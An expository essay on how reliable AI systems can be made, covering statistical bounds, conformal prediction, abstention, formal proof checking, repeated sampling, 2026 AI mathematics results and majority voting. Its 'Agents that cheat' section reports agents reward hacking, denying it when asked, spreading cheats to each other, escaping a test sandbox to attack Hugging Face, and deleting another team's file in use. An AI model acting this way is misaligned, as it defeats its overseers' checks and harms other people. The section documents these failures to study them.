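The three cars on Route 101 also show why miles are not independent tests. Waymo's cars share their software, so a layout that one car misreads is likely to cause the same mistake in the next. A million trips through ordinary junctions provide little evidence about how the cars will handle such a layout. The update after May was not enough. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the regulator found cars kept entering work zones despite the corrective steps. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that only long failure-free use can show that a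 fix worked.

### Conformal prediction

The rule of three gives a single ceiling on a whole system's failure rate. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, attaches a margin of error to each answer. It works with any predictor, including one that nobody understands.

Suppose a neural network predicts how long each day's deliveries will take, and the dispatcher wants a range that contains the true time on 90% of days. She has records of 999 days that are not in the network's training data.

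1. For each of these *calibration* days, calculate the error, meaning the difference between the predicted time and the actual time.
2. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 900th. Suppose it is 22 minutes.
4. For a new day, give the network's prediction plus or minus 22 minutes.

The proof assumes only that the 999 old days and the new day are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 days is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new day's error equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If its rank is 900 or lower, it is no larger than the 900th calibration error, and the true time falls inside the range. This happens with probability 900/1,000, or 90%.

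A poor network gets the same guarantee, but its larger errors make its ranges wider. A range of plus or minus five hours can contain the true value on 90% of days and still be too wide to be useful.

The 90% is also an average over all days. Suppose 80% of days are dry and 20% are snowy, and the range is right on 98% of dry days but only 58% of snowy ones. The overall figure is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, but a dispatcher who relies on the range on snowy days will be wrong 42% of the time. The 90% also averages over the different sets of 999 days she could have collected. For one particular set, the long-run figure will usually lie between about 88% and 92%.

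A guarantee for each individual case would be much more useful, but Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that it is essentially impossible without further assumptions. If cases vary continuously, so that no case repeats exactly, a method that guaranteed 90% for every case under every distribution would have to give ranges of infinite length. The dispatcher can instead calibrate separately for groups she names in advance, such as snowy days and dry days. Each group then gets its own 90% guarantee, provided she has enough records of each.

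### Uses with language models

For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, the method produces a set of answers instead of a range. The error score might be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the 900th calibration score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. The set may contain one answer for an easy question and five for a hard one.

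Allen Ren and colleagues used this in 2023 for robots that follow spoken instructions. A language model proposes several possible actions, and the robot acts only if the conformal set contains exactly one. If there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter and a person tells the robot to put a bowl in the microwave, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

Open-ended text has no fixed list of answers. Victor Quach and colleagues had a model keep generating answers, and calibrated a rule for when to stop so that the collection would contain an acceptable answer with a chosen probability. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead removed doubtful claims from a single answer. Their program splits the answer into separate claims, scores its confidence in each, and removes those that score below a cut-off. For each calibration question, it finds how high the cut-off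 must be to leave only true claims. With 999 calibration questions, applying the 900th lowest cut-off to new answers leaves them free of false claims with 90% probability. In their tests, the method could reach probabilities of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

An answer with every claim removed contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. This can make the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Suppose the program leaves 500 of 1,000 answers empty, and 100 of the other 500 contain a false claim. The method still meets its 90% guarantee, but one in five of the non-empty answers contains a false claim.

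John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a partial solution in 2024. Their method varies the guarantee by question. An answer on a difficult subject can then keep more of its claims, instead of losing almost all of them, but with a lower stated probability that all the remaining claims are correct.

### Abstention

Some methods control the error rate among the answers a system releases, which is usually what a user cares about. The system answers only when its confidence exceeds a cut-off, and the tester counts mistakes among those answers. If a classifier answers 3,000 fresh test cases without a mistake, the rule of three applies to the cases it answers. A tester who tries many cut-offs and keeps the best one has to allow for the greater chance of a lucky result.

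In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied a method of this kind to a classifier of ImageNet photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. They could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2% on the photographs it answered, but it answered only about 60% of the full set.

Abstention therefore reduces completeness in exchange for something close to soundness. The size of the reduction depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores are no better than random, a higher cut-off discards the same proportion of right and wrong answers, so the error rate does not change.

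### Why language models guess

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. In 2023, Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that some models must hallucinate at a certain rate even if their training data contain no errors. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes the model is *calibrated*, which here means statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in the kind of text it learned from.

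1. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear there only once.
2. Pick one statement at random and imagine that the model read it last. If it appears only once, it was new to the model at that point. The next birthday statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being new as well.
3. A calibrated model must give about the same total probability, 20%, to birthday statements that it has never seen.
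4. Nothing in the data shows which of the 365 possible dates is right for an unfamiliar person, so almost all of this 20% goes to false statements.

The hallucination rate is therefore at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus a term for any miscalibration and some small corrections. The bound does not apply to facts that follow a pattern, such as sums, and it shrinks for facts that the data repeat many times.

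A model can escape this bound by giving up calibration, for example by declining to state birthdays it does not know. Developers train models further after the initial stage, partly to encourage this. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the problem persists because of the way developers score their models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even for a birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

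Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence level t in advance and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

A comparison that OpenAI published with the paper shows how much the scoring rule matters. On a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If each wrong answer loses a point, which corresponds to t = 50%, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

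The argument about scoring explains an incentive, but changing that incentive doesn't guarantee a result. A model also needs accurate estimates of how likely it is to be right, and no scoring rule can supply them.

### "Hallucination is inevitable"

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli gave one of the Turing-style proofs that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. They assume that every input has one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination.

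Under this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. If "hallucination" means a false statement, as it usually does, the theorem does not apply to a system that can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines to answer everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates in this sense.

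Such a program is sound but very incomplete. The theorem rules out a model that answers every question correctly, and Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem on abstaining systems limits how much an accurate system can answer. Neither result prevents a system from being right whenever it answers.

### When the cases change

All of these bounds can fail under distribution shift. Suppose a planner fails whenever a bridge is closed, and a bridge is closed on one test day in 10,000. The planner has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, which would give it a ceiling of one failure in 1,000. If the firm then moves it to a town where a bridge is closed one day in 50, its failure rate will be 20 times the ceiling.

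Likewise, if snowy days rose from 20% of the total to 50%, the delivery-time range of plus or minus 22 minutes would be right on only 78% of days instead of 90%. An abstaining model can also lose its guarantee if its developers set the cut-off on questions about famous people and users then ask about obscure ones, because its confidence scores may be less reliable for obscure people. Kalai and Vempala's bound also depends on the mix of facts. The 20% in the example assumes that each person's birthday comes up in the same proportion as in the training text, so a user who asks only about people the model has barely read about may see a much higher rate.

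If the mix of cases changes but no set of cases becomes more likely by more than d, the failure rate rises by at most d. A planner with a ceiling of 0.1% therefore fails in at most 1.1% of cases after a shift of at most one percentage point. Very low ceilings are fragile, because a shift of one in a million could raise the failure rate from one in a billion to about one in a million.

When people know how the mix of cases has changed, they can correct for it by weighting the calibration examples, as Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019. If snowy days are now three times as common relative to dry ones, each snowy day in the records counts three times as much as each dry one. The correction assumes that delivery times on snowy days have not changed. It also needs some snowy days in the records, because no weight can make up for a type of case that is missing.

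Another remedy adjusts the ranges as results come in. In a method Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the dispatcher might raise her target by 4.5 percentage points after each day when the true time fell outside the range, and lower it by 0.5 points after each day when it fell inside. The adjustments cancel out when one day in ten is a miss. Whatever the weather, the share of misses over 1,000 days will be within about two percentage points of 10%.

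This guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution, but it covers only the long-run average. The misses may cluster in spells of bad weather, and the method may then give ranges so wide that they include every possible time. The method also needs the true answer after each prediction, which is easy to get for delivery times but much harder for a chatbot's claims about history, since people may never check them.

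A firm can also withdraw a system from conditions that its tests don't cover. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it took its cars off freeways in every market but kept them running on city streets, where it has most of its evidence. People made this decision to abstain for a whole class of roads, after the failures had occurred. To abstain on its own, a car would have to recognise that a closure is unfamiliar before driving into it. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no learning method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in general, though detection is possible under some restrictions on what those inputs can look like.

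## What does checking each answer guarantee?

A statistical ceiling describes how often a system fails over many cases. A checker can give a stronger guarantee about a single case because it examines the solution itself. For example, the dispatcher's distance checker makes the system sound, but not complete, no matter how unreliable the route planner is. This guarantee still holds if the firm replaces the planner, whereas the firm would need 3,000 new tests to set a new ceiling with the rule of three.

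For requirements that are harder to test, the checker also needs a certificate, which takes different forms in mathematics, logic and route planning.

### A formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The following lines state and prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
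  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Here h stands for a proof of "P and Q". The second line joins the two halves of h in reverse order, putting the proof of Q before the proof of P. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, confirms that h.right proves Q, that h.left proves P, and that the pair therefore proves "Q and P". The kernel would have rejected the proof if the halves had been in their original order.

A research proof can be many thousands of lines long, but the kernel applies the same kind of rule to every step, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later. The files for the ten mathematical results OpenAI published in August 2026 had a "sorry" count of zero, which means that no step lacked a proof, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). An author could also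 add an unjustified axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses.

People still have to read the statement and its definitions. If a file defined "prime" so loosely that 9 counted, the kernel would accept a correct proof that 9 is prime. Discussing the August results, thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also warns that a Lean proof doesn't by itself show that a theorem matches its announcement.

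### A proof that a formula has no solution

If a logical formula has a solution, the solution is its own certificate. If it has none, a SAT solver can supply the list of clauses it learned during its search. Take this formula:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The solver's certificate might consist of one new clause, "x", followed by a claim of contradiction. To test the new clause, the checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 2, so x must be true. With x true, clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, so the formula has no solution.

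For each line of the certificate, the checker only fills in forced values until it reaches a conflict. It never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. But the certificate can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, all three numbers in some equation a² + b² = c² must have the same colour. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. Most specialists expect that no certificate format can keep every proof of this kind to a length that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

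### A bound on the length of a route

Suppose the dispatcher wants a route at most 2% longer than the shortest, and the planner offers a 100-kilometre route. The planner can give each of the 41 places, including the depot, a *radius*. The checker confirms that the radii of every pair of places add up to no more than the distance between them. A tour enters and leaves each place once, so the length of any tour is at least twice the sum of the radii.

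This bound is often too low when the addresses form clusters. The planner can raise it by putting *moats* around groups of addresses and giving each moat a width. Any tour has to cross each moat at least twice. For every pair of places, the checker now confirms that the two radii plus the widths of all moats separating the pair add up to no more than the distance between the two places.

If the radii add up to 40 kilometres and the moat widths to 9.1, every tour is at least 2 × 49.1 = 98.2 kilometres long. The 100-kilometre route is therefore at most 1.9% longer than the shortest. The check takes only 820 comparisons, one for each pair of places, assuming distances are the same in both directions. It does not depend on how the planner chose the route, the radii or the moats.

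If the best bound the planner can find is 95 kilometres, the checker has to reject the 100-kilometre route, even if that route is the shortest. This kind of certificate keeps the system sound, but a weak bound makes the system abstain on good routes.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a solver has a 1% chance of finding an acceptable solution on each independent attempt. If it makes 300 attempts, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a system with a perfect checker succeeds about 95% of the time. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, the same reliability takes about 30,000 attempts, and if it is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

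The user does not know in advance how likely each attempt is to succeed. By the rule of three, 300 failures in a row suggest only that the chance is below about 1% per attempt. The user still can't tell whether the problem needs 30,000 attempts or the solver will never solve it.

A language model usually gives every possible text, including any correct answer, at least a small probability. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that such a model would solve every problem they set if it had unlimited attempts. As with universal search, this is little help if the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe.

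An average chance of success can be misleading, as with a planner that is "90% reliable". If a solver has a 2% chance per attempt on half of its problems and no chance on the rest, its average is 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them.

### Experiments with repeated sampling

Brown and colleagues tested this by asking language models to attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same setup, at less than a third of the cost. These models are now old, but the results show how success changes with the number of attempts.

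On 128 mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the right answer 27% of the time on average. Iyengar (2026) calculates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | If all were equally hard |
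|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 61% | 96% |
| 100 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 solved many of the hardest problems but took 100 times as much computation. Adding a different model may help less than expected. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

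Brown and colleagues had eight models from the Pythia family try competitive programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training, in which case the remedy would be a different model.

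### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides good evidence about how well AI systems search for solutions, because a proof checker can determine whether an answer is right. If a system fails to produce a proof that passes the checker, that shows a limit of its search.

In September 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. It asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down when the motion starts smoothly. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others on 1 September. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

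Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to answer a similar question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the new result. Eighty-eight hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof, which Quanta Magazine reports gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

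The agents used about 130 billion tokens on this problem, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents shared 2.7 million messages, staff used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups, and OpenAI switched to a better version of the model partway through. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, kept every attempt separate, so their results do not show how far this kind of shared search can go.

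A month earlier, OpenAI had reported no success on any Millennium problem. It estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The researcher Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi, said that OpenAI had also tried other major problems "without success" but had not spent much on each. The September effort used a stronger model and far more computing, so the August failures were weak evidence of what was possible. The September success does not show that the same effort would solve the other Millennium problems, since OpenAI had moved agents off them before the search was over.

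The $2,000 also leaves out failed attempts. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried and failed to solve. Other projects have published this number. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives results for two Google DeepMind projects on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* covers AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves programs to search for mathematical objects.

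| Project | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 |
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | solved 4, found forgotten solutions to 9 |
| DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 | solved 9 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | not published | solved 10 |

The May project cost a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every problem tried, each solution cost nearly $12,000. These rates are for particular models and lists of problems, and the models have improved since. But they show why a user can't judge from a list of successes how likely a model is to solve the next problem. The mathematician Terence Tao described the successes as scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures".

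The choice of problem matters too. After OpenAI announced its ten results, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic gave the same problems to Claude Fable, which was already available, and had solutions to five within 24 hours. The model had a general prompt and no internet access. It could have solved those five earlier, but nobody had given it the problems with enough computing power.

Checks were much less reliable at catching wrong answers when mathematicians had no formal proof to examine. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without experts. After experts reviewed the answers, the company thought at least five were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

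In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, and Aaronson observed the next day that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Some had Lean certificates, so mathematicians could rely on those theorems before working out why they were true. They couldn't rely on the others until people had read the proofs.

### When the checker makes mistakes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes proof checkers, which do not accept wrong proofs, from unit tests and AI judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers. A *unit test* runs a program on a few inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a faulty program can pass if the fault affects only untested inputs.

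When right answers are rare, a checker with a small error rate can still accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 0.1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

More attempts do not help. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that makes N independent attempts and releases one accepted answer at random. If an attempt has probability s of being accepted and probability a of being both right and accepted, the system releases a right answer with probability

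(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The system's chance of being right can't exceed the first factor, a/s, which is about 9% in this example. The system is right 6% of the time after 100 attempts, 9% after 1,000, and still 9% after a million.

For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could pass only about one in 9,000 wrong answers. Two checkers that each pass 1% of wrong answers would achieve this if their mistakes were independent, because only one wrong answer in 10,000 would get past both. But if both checkers pass the same wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 9%. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges.

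Adding more judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time. One in ten wrong answers is deceptive, and each judge accepts a deceptive answer 60% of the time. No judge accepts the other wrong answers. With one judge, about 94% of accepted answers are right. With a majority vote of very many judges, almost every right answer passes, but so does almost every deceptive one, and the share falls to 91%. Iyengar observed this effect with real judges on mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

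Checkers can also reject right answers, which makes a system less complete. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software faults in their study had unreliable tests, which could pass a repair on one run and fail the same repair on another. For 35 of the 122 programming contest problems they examined, some solutions known to be correct failed the tests. In a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at only one problem, and that problem's answer key was wrong.

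People who aren't trained to judge a proof often use AI to check it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that users post 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked but no human has read. If the checking model misses the same kinds of errors that the writing model makes, passing the check adds little evidence that the proof is correct.

### Agents that cheat

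In the calculations above, wrong answers pass the check only by accident. An agent can also look for ways to pass without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might edit the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs. The better the agent searches, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the checker.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, on average across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results.

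| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top may be partly chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan counts some behaviour that no checker was meant to catch, such as an agent crossing a boundary it should have respected, so these scores don't measure how often wrong answers pass a checker.

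Even a low cheating rate can mean that most accepted results on hard tasks are cheats. Suppose an agent cheats in 4.1% of runs, however hard the task is, and the checker accepts every cheat. If the agent honestly solves 60% of tasks, about 6% of the accepted results are cheats, but if it honestly solves only 1%, about 80% of them are cheats.

Other tests have found cheating to be common. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

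Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work, as the agents in the Navier–Stokes search did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When agents saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

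Iyengar's formula assumes that attempts are independent, and copying of this kind breaks that assumption. Once one agent finds a flaw in the checker, many later accepted answers may exploit it. An operator who discovers a cheat therefore has to reject it and also keep other agents from seeing it.

The solver must also be unable to manipulate the checker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A checker is harder to attack if it runs on a separate machine and the agents cannot read its tests. A Lean proof gives agents fewer ways to cheat, because the kernel checks every step, but they could still try to prove an easier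 statement than the one the user meant.

### Problems without a written standard

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A checker that measured only free space would have accepted this. Someone could add a rule against deleting files in use, but the checker would still lack other rules, such as one against deleting the only copy of an old file.

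The *specification gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. A perfect checker doesn't close it. Even in mathematics, people have to decide what counts as a solution. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. DeepMind's May project was limited to problems that someone had already written in formal logic.

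On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof of Erdős Problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved one of these problems on its own before any human had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. A proof checker would not have caught this, because the statement being proved did not include Barreto's condition that nobody had solved the problem before.

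For many tasks, nobody can write an adequate standard. The couple planning a wedding may recognise a bad seating plan when they see one, but be unable to list everything that could make a plan bad. They can check a few plans themselves, but not the 10,000 that a hard search might need. A model trained to predict their verdicts could check more, but it would make mistakes, and a long search would tend to find bad plans that it wrongly approves. Brown and colleagues found that when such a scoring model chose the answers, results stopped improving after about 100 attempts, even though further attempts produced right answers to more of the problems.

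Another approach is to have AI translate an informal request into a formal one. But no checker can confirm that the translation is faithful, because that would require a formal version of the original request. People have to read the translation and judge whether it matches what they meant.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems that act in the world. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for three components:

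- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model might be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range of values to allow for different patients. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any year to be below one in 10,000. The verifier would have to prove this for every patient within the range, even for combinations of meals and exercise that no test had covered. Dalrymple and colleagues would count a proved limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, since they do not insist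 on certainty.

One objection is that nobody can specify what "safe" means for a system with many uses. A limit on blood sugar is easy to state, but a general assistant could cause harm through advice, persuasion or code, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Supporters can reply that a specification can rule out a few disasters without capturing everything people value, or that the system can work only in areas where engineers already have clear requirements. Either approach makes the proposal more practical, but the guarantee then doesn't cover harms that nobody specified.

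The world model raises a different difficulty, because a proof about equations applies to a patient only if the equations describe that patient well enough. The patient might take a drug that the model omits, or the tube might get blocked. Engineers can widen the ranges to cover more possibilities, but the controller then has to be safe in all of them. If the ranges are wide enough, the only controller they can prove safe from low blood sugar may be one that never gives insulin, which would be as useless as a route planner that always abstains.

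Engineers could also monitor the patient and switch to a simple backup when the readings no longer fit the model. This helps if the mismatch shows up in time and the backup is safe. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, the model would have to predict what they do with the assistant's answers, and it is unclear what a safe backup would be once someone has acted on bad advice.

The verifier now looks more achievable than it did in 2024, because AI systems can write long formal proofs in hours. These systems may also help engineers build world models and draft specifications. But a proof checker can't check whether a model matches the world. Someone using a model in which the July test environment had no exit could have given a valid proof that the agents would never reach Hugging Face.

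## Can unreliable solvers be combined into a reliable one?

Unreliable solvers can form a very reliable system if they seldom make the same mistake. A system can also use an unreliable solver safely if a method with a proven guarantee limits the damage from wrong answers. With a trusted checker, one good answer is enough, because the checker can pick it out. Voting is useful when there is no such checker.

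### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and a solver gets each step right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability is 37%, and with 99.99% it is 90%.

Language models seem to fail in this way on some long tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit method for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and asked for longer and longer lists of moves. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors were accumulating, which suggests that the models' reasoning had not suddenly broken down.

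In practice, a solver notices some of its mistakes before they do harm. *MASIF* (2026), a study of errors in multi-agent AI systems, found that agents corrected 20.3% of local errors and worked around another 14.3%. If the solver in the example corrected or worked around the same 34.6% of its mistakes, its chance of finishing 1,000 steps would rise from 0.004% to about 0.14%.

Voting helps far more. Suppose three solvers attempt each step independently and the system takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least two solvers err, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The system then completes 1,000 steps about 74% of the time. With five solvers, that rises to about 99%.

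### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

The mathematician John von Neumann studied this idea when computers were built from valves and relays that often failed. His Caltech lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), treated error as "an essential part of the process" of computing. He assumed that every component, including those that count the votes, gives a wrong output with some fixed probability.

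Suppose a voter takes three inputs and itself errs 1% of the time. If each input is wrong with a small probability η, the voter's output is wrong with probability of about 0.01 + 3η². Repeating the vote at every stage therefore holds the error at about 1.03%, however many stages there are. Without voting, it would keep growing. (If the voters err more than one time in six, this no longer works.)

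The final output still can't be more reliable than the last voter. Tripling the equipment at every stage also makes a deep circuit enormous. Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and read the bundle's value from the state of most of them. Between operations, extra components compare wires within a bundle and correct the ones that disagree with the majority. Adding wires can then make the probability that most of a bundle is wrong as small as the designer likes. Gács (1986) points out that stored information also decays in such a machine, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

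A system of language models has an easier task in one respect, because an ordinary program can count the votes almost perfectly.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported that a system called MAKER had solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, wrote in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models working alone had failed completely beyond about eight discs in Apple's experiments with the puzzle.

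MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and had it make only one move per call. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call.

For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The effect of this rule is easy to calculate when there is only one wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a vote is right.

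1. Suppose the right answer wins by k votes after the wrong answer has received a votes. That sequence of votes has probability pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ.
2. Swap every right vote in the sequence with a wrong one. The wrong answer now wins by k votes, with probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ.
3. The second probability is always ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the first, whatever a is.
4. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

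The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves, assuming independent votes.

| Lead required | Success if 1 vote in 100 is wrong | Success if 1 vote in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.99% |

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 1,000 times less likely, so the system can handle a task about 1,000 times as long. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

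The run needed at least three answers for every move, or more than three million calls to the model. Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates and costs on a sample of moves and chose gpt-4.1-mini. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with other commercial models. More advanced reasoning models were also accurate enough, but they would have cost more overall, even if they needed fewer votes.

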